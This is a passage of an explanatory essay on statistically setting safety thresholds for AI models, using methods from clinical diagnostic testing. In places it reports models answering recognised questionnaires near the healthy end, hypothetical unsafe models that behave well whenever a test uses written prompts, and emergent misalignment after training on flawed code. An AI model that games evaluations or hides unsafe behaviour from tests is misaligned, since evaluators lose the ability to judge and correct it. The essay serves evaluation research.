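The averages probably understate how far accuracy will fall on new patients. Both studies compare a sample's apparent accuracy at its own best cutoff with the population's accuracy at the population's best cutoff. By this comparison, Youden's index was 5.2 points too high in Edinburgh samples of 100, because sensitivity was 6.5 points too high and specificity 1.3 points too low. But a researcher who recommends a cutoff of 7 will get the population's accuracy at 7, where the index is lower than at the population's best cutoff of 11. The average drop in the index on new patients would therefore be more than 5.2 points.

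Researchers often mistake this noise for a real difference between groups. Bhandari and colleagues reviewed 14 recent studies of the Edinburgh scale, in which the best cutoff ranged from 8 to 13. Many of the researchers suggested that an unusual cutoff suited the particular group of women they had studied, and none attributed it to a small sample or to having tuned the cutoff to their own data. The pooled data showed no evidence that the scale's accuracy differed between subgroups. Evaluators who test ten coding models and ten chatbots and find a different threshold for each group should suspect chance first.

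The simplest remedy is to fix the threshold before looking at the data. When Levis and colleagues applied the cutoff of 8 to every sample instead of tuning it, the average error in sensitivity was less than one percentage point at every sample size. Estimates from individual samples still varied, but they no longer tended to be too high. If no earlier threshold exists, evaluators can choose one using some of the reference systems and measure its error rates on the rest.

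Splitting the data gives unbiased error rates, but the threshold comes from a smaller sample. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, built a machine-learning system that estimates how depressed people are from recorded interviews. At the conventional cutoff, it caught 59% of the people in its test set who screened positive on a questionnaire, with a specificity of 90%. Choosing a threshold on a separate set of 56 interviews, 15 of which the model classified as positive, didn't improve the results, which they attribute to the small sample. The system's area under the ROC curve also differed considerably between the two sets, at 0.76 on those interviews and 0.89 on the 56 test interviews.

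Bootstrapping avoids the split. The evaluator randomly draws ten safe and ten unsafe systems from the originals, allowing repeats, and recalculates the threshold. Doing this a thousand times shows how much the threshold varies. Applying each new threshold to the original systems also gives an estimate of the optimism, which the evaluator can subtract from the reported accuracy. Levis and colleagues recommend considering such methods but say the methods need more testing for mental health screening. Resampling also can't produce an unsafe system that scores lower than all ten the evaluator found.

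### How many unsafe systems it takes to support a claim

Evaluators who want at most 5% of unsafe systems to pass cannot guarantee this by choosing the threshold that passes 5% of the unsafe reference systems. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this method on 1,000 simulated data sets, each with about 500 cases of the type that was most important to classify correctly. Only about half of the resulting thresholds met the 5% limit for new cases. An estimate of the 5% point is about as likely to be too lenient as too strict. With more data, thresholds that are too lenient exceed the limit by less, but they remain almost as common.

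A guarantee needs a margin of safety, and we can calculate it without assuming any particular distribution. Suppose again that the threshold is the lowest score among *n* unsafe systems. More than 5% of all unsafe systems would pass only if every one of the *n* happened to come from the top 95% of scores. The probability of that is at most 0.95ⁿ. For a general limit α and an accepted risk δ of breaking it, the requirement is

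(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, or n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With both set at 5%, n must be at least 59. With fewer systems, even the strictest threshold that the data can supply isn't strict enough. This table gives the best claim available with 95% confidence:

| Independent unsafe systems tested | Best claim about the share that would pass |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | at most 26% |
| 20 | at most 14% |
| 30 | at most 10% |
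| 59 | at most 5% |
| 299 | at most 1% |

If the threshold was fixed in advance and all eight model organisms in Hollinsworth and colleagues' lie-detection test failed, the result would support a claim, with 95% confidence, that at most 31% of similar unsafe systems would pass. With ten unsafe systems, that limit is 26% if all of them fail and 39% if one passes.

Accepting more risk reduces the number of systems required. A 10% limit with 95% confidence needs 29, and a 5% limit with 90% confidence needs 45. (Tong and colleagues print these two figures the wrong way round, as their own formula shows.)

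The guarantee also causes more safe systems to fail. In the running example, the lowest of 59 unsafe scores would typically be about 7, and a threshold of 7 fails about three quarters of safe systems. A threshold at the true 5% point, 13.6, fails 19%. With more unsafe systems, the evaluator can set a higher threshold under the same guarantee. A sample of 93 allows the second-lowest score, and a sample of 181 allows the fifth-lowest, which is typically about 11.

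If evaluators assume that scores are normally distributed, they can make the 5% claim with only ten unsafe systems. Standard statistical tables put the threshold 2.91 sample standard deviations below the sample mean. If the sample had the same mean (30) and standard deviation (10) as the running example, the threshold would be 30 − 29.1, or 0.9. Only a nearly perfect system would pass, and the claim would depend on the shape of the distribution's lower tail, where nobody had observed any scores.

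### Models from the same family

These calculations assume that the systems are independent. Tong and colleagues list this as a limitation, since their method requires each case to be an independent draw from the same distribution. Language models often share a base model, training data or a developer. Ten unsafe models fine-tuned from one base model on slightly different data may all have nearly the same score, in which case evaluators learn little from the tenth after testing the first nine.

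Survey statisticians handle the same problem when they interview several people per household. If *n* models come in families of *m*, and *r* is the correlation between the scores of two models from the same family, the effective number of models is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The effective number of models is *n* if *r* is 0 and falls to the number of families if *r* is 1, when all models in a family have the same score. For 20 models in four families of five with a correlation of 0.6, it is 20/3.4, or about six. If each group were like this, the standard error of *c* would be more than 2 points, compared with 1.3 if the 20 models in each group were independent.

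Adding models to the same four families barely helps, because the effective number never exceeds 4/0.6, or about 6.7, however many models each family has. Adding one model from each of ten new families would help more. Reaching an effective number of 59 with five models per family would take about 200 models from 40 families. This estimate is rough because the formula describes the precision of an average, while the guarantee depends on the lowest scores.

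Leaderboard results are good evidence that language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random guessing among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

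On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company increased agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture increased it by about 8. Agreement also rose with accuracy. On the smaller leaderboard, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy added about 5 points, while a shared company added only 2. The best models from competing companies may therefore be less independent than they seem. Kim and colleagues also found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that agreed on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

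Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better sign of independence than the company name. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how much one model's text helped a compression program shorten another's. They adjusted for how often each character appeared, so the measure reflected patterns in the order of the text. They then scored how often each pair of models made the same mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

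The pairs with the most similar text averaged 0.167, and those with the least similar text averaged 0.086. Similarity of meaning made almost no difference, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139. So evaluators could use compression to look for more varied reference systems, but even the most different pairs shared more mistakes than expected by chance.

Each of the 38 models appears in 37 of the 703 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent observations. Tieman and Markou therefore calculated their margins of error by resampling whole models. Evaluators with families of models should likewise resample whole families when they bootstrap a threshold.

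Neither study provides a value of *r* for safety scores. Both measured how often models choose the same wrong answers, and two models could do that often while having different rates of unsafe responses. Evaluators can estimate *r* from their own reference systems, but four families are too few to do it well, so trying several values is safer. With 20 models in four families, a correlation of 0.3 gives an effective number of models of about nine, and a correlation of 0.9 gives about four. These calculations also assume that there is a wider population of models to sample from, which is a separate difficulty.

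### The candidate's own score

The candidate gave an unsafe response to 28 of 200 prompts, or 14%. If the prompts were drawn independently from a wider set, the standard error of this score is √(0.14 × 0.86/200), or 2.5 percentage points. The 95% margin is 4.8 points, so the candidate's long-run rate could plausibly be from 9% to 19%, and the threshold of 15.7% is well inside that range.

Prompts can come in families too. If the 200 prompts are ten variations on each of 20 templates, and responses to the same template have a correlation of 0.2, they provide only as much information as 71 independent prompts, and the margin grows to 8 points. Running the same 200 prompts again averages out some of the randomness in the candidate's responses, but it doesn't show how the candidate would respond to different prompts.

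A 5-point margin can also be too wide for comparing the candidate with the threshold. If the reference systems answered the same 200 prompts, an unusually provocative set would have raised their scores as well as the candidate's, so some of the error would cancel out. The amount that cancels depends on how far the prompts that provoke one model also provoke the others.

The false-pass rate of 7.7% already includes unsafe systems that pass because of a lucky draw of prompts, so adding the candidate's measurement error would count it twice. The reference systems' scores come from the same test and contain the same kind of error. For example, a safe system with a long-run rate of 10% has a standard error of 2.1 points on 200 prompts, which accounts for 4.5 of the safe group's variance of 16.

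We can use this to estimate how much a longer test would help. Removing the measurement error from both groups would reduce their standard deviations to about 3.4 and 9.5, and the error rate at *c* would fall from 7.7% to 6.0%. Most of the errors would remain even with unlimited similar prompts, because some unsafe systems have lower true rates of unsafe responses than some safe ones.

### Reliable change

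Psychotherapy researchers met the problem of measurement error early. A patient who scores 48 before treatment and 51 after it has crossed the cutoff of 50 on Jacobson and Truax's invented questionnaire, but a 3-point difference could easily be noise. In 1984 Jacobson, Follette and Revenstorf proposed a second requirement to deal with such cases, and Christensen and Mendoza corrected the formula two years later. The reliable change index is

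RC = (score after − score before) / S_diff

S_diff is the standard deviation that the differences between scores before and after treatment would have if no one had really changed. It equals s × √2 × √(1 − reliability), where s is the standard deviation of scores before treatment and reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. The formula includes √2 because both scores contain error.

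Jacobson and Truax assume a standard deviation of 7.5 and a reliability of 0.80, which makes S_diff 4.74. Their imaginary patient improved by 15 points, so RC is 15/4.74, or 3.16. An RC above 1.96 would occur less than 5% of the time without real change, so this improvement counts as reliable. The patient who went from 48 to 51 has an RC of only 0.63. On this questionnaire, a change must be at least 9.3 points to count as reliable, which is nearly half the distance between the two groups' means.

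Patients count as recovered only if they cross the cutoff and change reliably. Jacobson and Truax note that the second requirement is unnecessary when the groups don't overlap, since anyone who crosses the gap between them must have changed a great deal. According to *Reliable and Clinically Significant Change (RCSC)*, people who cross the cutoff without changing reliably probably started close to it and may be likely to relapse.

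The result depends on which measure of reliability the researcher uses. Testing people twice and correlating their scores gives a lower figure than measuring how consistent their answers are across questions, because some people really change between tests. Evans prefers the consistency measure for this reason. Evaluators have an advantage because a model with fixed weights doesn't change between tests, and they can test it as often as they like.

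Reliable change is useful when a developer retrains a model that failed. Suppose the model's score falls from 18% to 14%, with a fresh set of 200 prompts each time. The standard error of the difference is 3.7 points, so RC is 4/3.7, or 1.1. The model now passes, but there is little evidence that the retraining had any effect. The score would have to fall to about 11% for the change to count as reliable. Using the same prompts both times would usually make the comparison more precise, as long as the developer hadn't trained on them.

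The index is less useful for a candidate that takes the test once, because there is no earlier score to compare with. Evaluators can still borrow the idea that a verdict near the threshold needs more evidence than one far from it.

### The grey zone

A grey zone, the band of scores in which systems get further testing, needs two thresholds. Diagnostic researchers use "ruling out" for clearing cases below the lower threshold and "ruling in" for flagging cases above the upper one. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) analyse this arrangement for breast cancer screening in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*. In their setting, an AI system clears the patients with the lowest scores, recalls those with the highest, and leaves the rest to a radiologist.

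In one illustration, the AI system clears 45% of healthy patients and recalls another 5%, so the radiologist reads only half of the healthy cases. Under the assumed distributions, the system would also clear about 13% of patients with the disease, and no radiologist would read their cases. The lower threshold therefore has to be strict enough to be safe without the second test.

One way to set the two thresholds is to limit each error separately. If at most 5% of unsafe systems may pass without further testing and at most 5% of safe ones may fail without it, the grey zone runs from 13.6 to 16.6. About 14% of safe systems and 4% of unsafe ones fall inside it. The candidate, at 14, is also in the grey zone.

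That zone assumes that the evaluators know the two distributions. They could instead make the zone cover every score for which sampling error might change the verdict. The relevant standard error combines the threshold's and the candidate's. For a score of 14 with ten systems per group and 200 prompts, it is √(1.9² + 2.5²), or about 3.1 points. If we keep *c* at 15.7, the zones look like this:

| Systems per group | Grey zone with 200 prompts | Grey zone with 1,600 prompts |
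| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10.2 to 22.6 | 11.7 to 19.9 |
| 50 | 11.1 to 21.6 | 13.4 to 18.2 |

With ten systems per group and 200 prompts, about half of safe systems and a fifth of unsafe ones fall in the grey zone. Adding only prompts or only reference systems narrows the zone somewhat. The candidate's result of 14 is inside all four grey zones, and narrowing the zone enough to exclude it would take roughly 100 systems per group and 2,800 prompts. That may be a reason to accept that the test can't settle this case.

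The right follow-up depends on why the system is in the zone. If its score is imprecise, more prompts will help. The evaluators should decide in advance how many to add and combine the new results with the old ones, because letting a developer repeat the test until the model passes makes it more likely to pass by luck. A system with a long-run rate of 20% has about a 6% chance of scoring below 15.7% on one test of 200 prompts. Given five attempts, it has a 28% chance of passing at least once.

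If safe and unsafe systems really have similar rates in that range, more of the same prompts won't separate them, and the candidate needs a different kind of test. Mastrianni and colleagues show that the value of a second test depends on how its scores correlate with those of the first. If a system must pass both tests, the combination works best when the tests catch different unsafe systems but raise false alarms about the same safe ones. The reverse is true when passing either test is enough. Evaluators who worry most about false passes will usually want to require both passes, so their second test should look for problems in a different way. After a test that counts unsafe responses, they might have experts try to provoke the model over long conversations, or use probes that read its internal activations.

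Some systems will still be in the grey zone afterwards, so the evaluators need to decide before they begin how to treat them. If a false pass is much worse than a false fail, the natural rule is to fail these systems. But if the evaluators have no further test, this rule makes the lower threshold the pass mark. With ten systems per group and 200 prompts, the pass mark would drop from 15.7 to 10.2, and nearly half of all safe systems would fail.

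## Why is a population of AI models unlike a group of patients?

A margin of error shows how far a threshold might move if evaluators drew another sample of systems from the same population. It is easy to picture drawing another sample of patients. The GAD-7, for example, is a seven-question anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21, with higher scores meaning more anxiety. Researchers looking for a cutoff can give it to people who visit a group of clinics, then have clinicians interview them to decide who has an anxiety disorder. According to *The theoretical and practical determination of clinical cut-offs*, the original cutoff of 10 came from a comparison with such interviews. It correctly classified 89% of people with generalised anxiety disorder and 82% of people without it.

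Evaluators of AI models can't take for granted three things that are true of the patients in such a study. The patients would exist whether or not anyone ran the study. Each patient is one person, so nobody has to decide what to count. And the diagnosis comes from an interview rather than from the questionnaire.

### Which models are the population?

The population could be all released models, the successive versions that one developer trains, or models that nobody has built yet, and the choice affects the threshold. Suppose the evaluators in the running example take their safe group from one careful developer, whose models have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2. With the same unsafe group, *c* drops from 15.7 to 11.7, and the candidate with 14% fails. If another developer's safe models had a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 4, 72% of them would also fail, even though the threshold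 was calculated correctly for the first developer's models.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, point out that nobody has settled what the population of language models is. When they wrote, one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were built on very few base models, and some were specialised for tasks such as writing code. Some researchers study a few well-chosen models, while others study thousands.

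A random sample from that leaderboard would represent only the models on it. An amateur's experiment that nobody uses would count as much as a model with hundreds of millions of users. Weighting models by usage would better reflect the public's exposure to harm, but a handful of models would then make up nearly the whole population.

Safety evaluators usually care most about the next generation of models, because those are the models they will have to pass or fail, but nobody can sample from that generation yet. Sühr and colleagues suggest that progress may be too fast for anyone to define a meaningful population of models. If so, researchers would need measurement methods that don't require one.

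Clinical samples, like samples of models, are often far from random, since researchers recruit whoever attends a convenient clinic. But clinical researchers can report the patients' age, sex and severity of illness, which helps readers judge how far the results apply to other patients. There is no agreed list of characteristics to report for models. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) checked whether human tests of sexism, racism and morality work on 17 models. The researchers left out two standard checks, factor analysis and a measure of consistency called Cronbach's alpha, because both need a proper sample of individuals and it is unclear what that would be for language models.

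The model versions that one developer saves during training, called checkpoints, are a population that evaluators can list and sample. But a threshold set from them applies only to that developer, and the checkpoints' scores are likely to be so correlated that dozens of them provide little more information than a few.

### What counts as one system?

People usually use a model through a product that combines its weights (the numbers it learned in training) with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools such as web search, and safeguards such as filters. The same weights might score 14% with the usual system prompt, 25% without it and 5% behind a filter. With a threshold of 15.7%, the 25% score would fail and the other two would pass.

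The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, defines "model" in two ways for this reason. When a company assesses a model's risks, "model" covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. When the company compares one model with another, "model" means a single version. The code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, according to the European Commission.

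A threshold from reference groups is a comparison, so a pass applies only to the version tested. This matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then remove the system prompt and the filter. The candidate's 14% result would be poor evidence about the model without them.

Researchers also disagree about whether a model is more like an individual or a population. Jung and colleagues treat each model as an individual, as most studies do. Sühr and colleagues describe studies that compare the range of answers from one model with the range in a human population, and others that create "individuals" by prompting a model to adopt different personas. One model could then supply a reference group of a hundred, but all of them would share the same weights, and the results might depend on which personas the researchers chose.

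The unit of comparison should be whatever the pass-fail decision is about. If a company is deciding whether to release a chatbot, evaluators should test the whole chatbot and compare it with equally complete reference systems. If they compared a filtered candidate with unfiltered reference models, the result would largely reflect the filter.

### Who says a reference model is safe?

The label "safe" often means only that nobody has found a serious fault. The EU code shows what this looks like in a rule. It excuses companies from some duties, including independent external evaluation, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". To be a safe reference model, a model must meet three conditions:

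- It was on the market before the safety chapter's publication, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The company knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on tests of general and dangerous capabilities. The company must also not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The code uses no unsafe group, so the reference model's scores serve as the threshold.

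Under the first condition, an older model can qualify by its release date, as long as the company understands it and nobody has grounds for concern. A release date is much weaker evidence than a diagnosis, though this may be a reasonable administrative rule, since older models are generally less capable and the public has already used them for some time. If a reference model loses its safe status, the code gives a company that relied on it six months to find another one or complete the assessment it skipped.

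Clinical labels can be wrong too. *The UNICEF/Washington Group Child Functioning Module*, which checked a questionnaire about children's disabilities against clinical assessments in Fiji, notes that all such studies are limited by treating the clinical assessment as perfectly accurate. But clinicians at least look for the condition directly, whereas people can label a model "safe" without looking very hard.

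### Circular labels

The easiest way to label models is to give them another safety test. It has to differ from the test being evaluated, for the same reason that judges in the contrasting-groups method shouldn't see people's scores. Clinical researchers call it incorporation bias when the test being evaluated helps determine the diagnosis it is compared with. *Bladder pain syndrome*, the protocol for a study of women with chronic pelvic pain, excludes the tests being evaluated from the expert panel's diagnosis.

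With AI models, the problem can arise even when the labels come from a different test, if the two tests are similar. Suppose both mainly measure how readily a model refuses requests, their scores have a correlation of 0.8, and refusing is unrelated to the harm of concern. Evaluators use the first test to label the higher-scoring half of the models safe and the rest unsafe. If the scores are normally distributed, the second test will separate these groups with an area under the ROC curve of 0.88, so it will look like a good safety test even though its scores are unrelated to harm.

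### When the safe group contains unsafe systems

Jacobson and Truax's marital-satisfaction example shows how much a contaminated reference group can affect a cutoff. They studied 30 couples in marital therapy, using a questionnaire on which higher scores mean a happier relationship. With norms from a representative sample of married people, cutoff *c* was 96.5, close to the 97 that marital therapists already used by convention. This was too lenient, because the unhappy couples in the sample had pulled the "functional" distribution towards the dysfunctional one. Jacobson and Truax therefore fell back on cutoff *a*, which was 105.2.

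The choice of cutoff greatly affected how many couples counted as recovered. Under *a*, 10 of the 30 did. Under the conventional cutoff of 97, applied to the published scores with reliable change still required, 15 did. Cutoff *b*, 79.4, would have been worse still. It was below the average score of 81.6 for couples starting therapy, so the typical couple would have counted as functional before treatment.

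The cutoffs also suggest that the norm group was mixed. The standard deviations implied by *a* and *b* are 17.8 for the norm group and 11.8 for the couples in therapy. (With these figures, the usual formula gives a *c* of 94.9, and the midpoint of the means is 98.3, so the published 96.5 must come from slightly different numbers.) If scores in a safe group vary surprisingly widely, evaluators should check the group's labels.

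In the running example, suppose some of the systems in the safe group are in fact unsafe and score like the rest of the unsafe group. Evaluators who don't know this will calculate *c* from the mixed group's mean and standard deviation:

| Share of the "safe" group that is unsafe | Cutoff *c* | Unsafe systems that pass | Truly safe systems that fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.7 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
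| 5% | 18.3 | 12% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 19.9 | 16% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 21.9 | 21% | 0.1% |

If a fifth of the systems in the safe group are actually unsafe, the group's mean rises from 10 to 14 and its standard deviation from 4 to 9.8. The higher mean alone would raise *c* to 18.6, and the wider spread raises it further to 21.9.

Jacobson and Truax's remedy also works here, because cutoff *a* stays at 10 no matter how many of the "safe" systems are mislabelled. However, it still fails half of the truly safe systems.

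The density crossover is less sensitive to this kind of mislabelling. With a fifth of the group mislabelled, the height of the "safe" curve is 0.8f₀ + 0.2f₁, where f₀ and f₁ are the heights of the true safe and unsafe curves. It meets the unsafe curve where

0.8f₀ + 0.2f₁ = f₁

which simplifies to f₀ = f₁. The crossover therefore stays at 17.4. Youden's index falls by a fifth at every threshold, but its peak is in the same place. To benefit from this, evaluators have to work from the actual scores, which takes a lot of reference systems. If they fit a normal curve to the mixed group, the crossover moves to 22.0, about as far as *c* does.

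All of this assumes that mislabelled systems score as badly as other unsafe ones. But people are unlikely to call a model safe if it responds unsafely to 30% of prompts, and more likely to mislabel one whose faults the usual tests miss. If the mislabelled fifth had the same scores as the truly safe systems, *c* would stay at 15.7 and the groups would look well separated, even though 92% of unsafe systems of that kind would pass.

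### Where better labels could come from

**Incident records** are useful because they are independent of the test. Companies that sign the EU code must report serious incidents to the authorities. For example, if a model may have contributed to serious harm to someone's health, they must report it within 15 days of learning of the model's involvement.

An incident is good evidence that a model is unsafe, but a clean record may only mean that few people have used the model. If a model causes serious harm in one conversation in a million, there is a 90% chance that its first 100,000 conversations will cause none, but after ten million, harm is almost certain. Labels based on the number of incidents would therefore tend to mark popular models as unsafe and obscure ones as safe. Evaluators should label models by incidents per conversation and leave out models with too little use. About three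 million conversations without a serious incident would support, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most one in a million, provided that someone would have noticed every incident.

Independent audits are the closest equivalent to a clinician's interview. Under the EU code, external evaluators must be financially independent of the company and get adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. The code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. At that rate, one team would need more than three years to audit 40 reference systems. Auditors can also miss faults, and their verdicts are useful as labels only if their methods differ from the test's.

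The same training can affect models differently, although **training history** seems more objective because a developer knows what it trained a model on. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) builds on a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues, who trained models on computer code with security flaws. The models began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as teaching material for a security course.

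Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the flawed code and, separately, on the educational version. The flawed-code versions gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational versions and none in 400 answers for the original model. Using the flawed-code models as unsafe references and the educational ones as safe references would therefore have been misleading. These rates are low and come from a single base model, so they don't show that the educational version is generally worse. Still, evaluators need to check how training changed a model's behavior before using the training data to label it safe or unsafe.

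Statistical methods can sometimes compensate for imperfect labels. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews methods for evaluating a medical test when there is no perfect reference to compare it with, and sorts them into four main groups.

The correction is simple if evaluators know how many labels are wrong. In the contaminated example, the "safe" group has a mean of 14. If a fifth of its systems are unsafe and those have a mean of 30, the truly safe systems must have a mean of (14 − 0.2 × 30)/0.8, or 10. A similar calculation recovers their standard deviation of 4, and *c* returns to 15.7. But if the evaluators guess that only a tenth of the group is unsafe, the corrected *c* is still about 20.

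Another approach is to combine several imperfect tests into one label, called a composite reference standard. *Addressing the need for economic modelling* gives the example of pneumonia caused by a particular bacterium, which researchers often diagnose by combining tests, including blood cultures. For AI models, evaluators could count a model as unsafe if it had caused an incident or failed an audit. This would catch more unsafe models than either source alone, but also mislabel more safe ones.

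Latent class analysis doesn't require anyone to decide which models are safe. As *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* explains, it treats each subject's true status as an unobserved variable that affects the results of several tests. Suppose every model takes three tests, each with a pass or a fail. If the tests make their errors independently, the share of models that fail all three is

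π × Se₁ × Se₂ × Se₃ + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − Sp₃)

where π is the base rate of unsafe models, and Se and Sp are each test's sensitivity and specificity. There is a similar equation for each of the eight possible patterns of results. The eight shares add up to 1, so seven of the equations carry independent information. That is just enough to estimate the seven unknowns, which are the base rate, three sensitivities and three specificities.

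The weak point is the assumption that the tests make their errors independently. Suppose all three tests use written prompts, and some unsafe models behave well whenever they get a written prompt. These models pass every test, so the analysis classes them as safe and overstates the sensitivity of all three tests. Analysts can allow for related errors, but *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* warns that different methods of doing this can give inconsistent estimates of accuracy. The tests must also measure the same thing, which is doubtful if one measures deception and another measures help with cyberattacks.

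Latent class analysis also needs a lot of data. Asselineau, Paye and colleagues applied it to five tests for a gut infection in 623 patients (*Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, 2018), and they still list sparse data among the method's risks. Five tests have 32 possible patterns of results, so 40 reference models would average about one per pattern.

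Audits and incident records are probably the best of these options to start with, because both can reveal faults that the test would miss. Statistical corrections can show how much a given amount of mislabelling would matter, but data from a few dozen models can't show how much mislabelling there is.

### Applying human cutoffs to models

Many psychological questionnaires already have cutoffs, so an evaluator could give them to AI models without using reference models. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) addressed ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients and asked them open questions about their pasts and relationships. They then gave the models more than 20 such questionnaires, covering anxiety, depression, autistic traits and other subjects. They reworded items that assumed a human life, changing "over the past week", for example, to "over your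 recent interactions with users". Claude declined to take part as a client.

Some of the scores would be alarming in a person. Gemini's Pro mode scored 22 out of 30 on the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, where 10 or more may indicate depression. But the scores depended heavily on how the researchers presented the questions. ChatGPT's extended-thinking mode scored 12 on the GAD-7, which counts as moderate anxiety in a person, when it got one question at a time, but 0 when it got the whole questionnaire at once. Khadangi and colleagues note that ChatGPT and Grok often recognised complete questionnaires and gave answers near the healthy end of the scale. However, one Grok mode's score on a questionnaire about autistic traits rose from 15 to 40 when it got all the questions at once, crossing the human screening threshold of 32.

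The therapist's manner affected the models' scores just as much. In a separate experiment with 100 sessions, GAD-7 scores were moderate or severe in 80% of sessions with a warm therapist and 96% of sessions with a therapist who used a cognitive therapy style. No scores were in that range when the therapist was neutral or set firm boundaries.

Anxious patients may also confide more in a warm therapist, but a score that changes this much can't be a fixed property of the weights. Khadangi and colleagues don't claim that it is, and they include the human ranges only as reference points that "carry no diagnostic meaning" for the models. They did find a more stable pattern, which a cutoff on the anxiety score would miss. When the models described themselves, they kept returning to training, evaluation and constraint, even when the therapist's style changed.

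The best cutoff for a questionnaire can vary even between groups of people. For generalised anxiety disorder, the best-balanced GAD-7 cutoff was 8 in *The Psychometric Properties and Clinical Utility of the Korean Version of GAD-7*, 7 in *Assessing anxiety among adolescents in Hong Kong*, and 5 among Latvian primary care patients in *The reliability and diagnostic accuracy of the GAD-7 and GAD-2*. Some of this variation may be chance, as with the depression questionnaires discussed earlier. Four of the chatbot modes scored exactly 7 when given one question at a time. They would screen positive for anxiety with the Hong Kong and Latvian cutoffs, but negative with the Korean cutoff and the original cutoff of 10.

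For a cutoff to carry over from one group to another, a given score has to mean the same thing in both. Sühr and colleagues describe the formal condition, called measurement invariance:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the test score, ξ is the trait, g is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. The condition is that people with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of scores, regardless of group. Researchers can't observe a trait directly, so they check whether the questions relate to one another in the same way in both groups.

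A score can look human without meeting this condition. On a personality questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5, many traits are measured with some questions where agreeing means more of the trait and some where it means less. The second kind is reverse-scored, so an answer of 4 ("agree") counts as 2. If a model answers 4 to everything and the two kinds are equally common, its average is 3. Human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model's score looks normal even though its answers didn't depend on the content of the questions. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found a bias towards agreeing in the models it tested, and suggests that it may come from training on human ratings, if people prefer models that agree with them.

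A test designed for humans may even rank models in the wrong order. Jung and colleagues compared models' scores on a sexism questionnaire with the language they used in reference letters for men and women, and their scores on a racism questionnaire with the neighbourhoods they recommended to Black and white users. In both cases, models with better scores tended to behave worse, so any pass mark on the questionnaire would tend to select the more biased models. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions, such as whether women are too easily offended, may trigger safeguards that a request for a reference letter does not.

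Other checks gave mixed results. When Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, one small model gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism questions. But scores on different tests were related much as they are in people, with models that scored higher on sexism also tending to score higher on racism, for example. Researchers who had checked only these relationships might have concluded that the tests worked. The exact correlations between scores and behaviour are uncertain, because Jung and colleagues compared each questionnaire with only one kind of behaviour and one of the 17 models couldn't follow the instructions for the behavioural tasks. Even so, evaluators shouldn't apply a human cutoff to models without first checking that the scores track how models behave.

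### What evaluators can do with models but not with patients

Models also have big advantages as test subjects. Repeated tests don't affect one another, because a model can start each one with no memory of the last. Jung and colleagues ran each model five times. They also gave 150 people two versions of each questionnaire in one session, and acknowledge that people may have remembered their first answers. Khadangi and colleagues could check the effect of memory directly by running half of the sessions in one experiment with a fresh chat for every question. This made little overall difference to how often the models returned to the same themes.

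Evaluators can also copy a model and change one thing about it. Nadaf trained copies of one model on bad data, and 27.7% of their answers were misaligned. When he removed a particular pattern from the model's internal activity throughout training, none were. Removing a random pattern of the same size changed nothing, so the improvement didn't come merely from interfering with the model. A psychologist would need identical copies of a patient to test the cause of a disorder this way.

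Comparing a model with an altered copy of itself is also more precise than comparing two groups of different models. Suppose evaluators want to know how much a fault raises the score in the running example. If they compare ten sound models with ten unrelated faulty ones, and the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between the means has a standard error of 1.8 points. If they instead add the fault to copies of the ten sound models, and the increase in score has a standard deviation of 2 points across models, the standard error of the mean increase is 0.6 points.

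Sühr and colleagues also mention the option of training all the models on the test task before comparing them, so that differences in how much practice each has already had matter less. Examiners could hardly make every student take the same course before an exam, and they could not erase what students had learned elsewhere.

These methods work well for finding out what a test responds to and what causes a fault. They don't solve the labelling problem, because a test that misses a fault will usually keep missing it however many times evaluators repeat the test. They also don't create a wider population. Ten altered copies of one model are still closely related, and they may not resemble the unsafe models that arise by accident.

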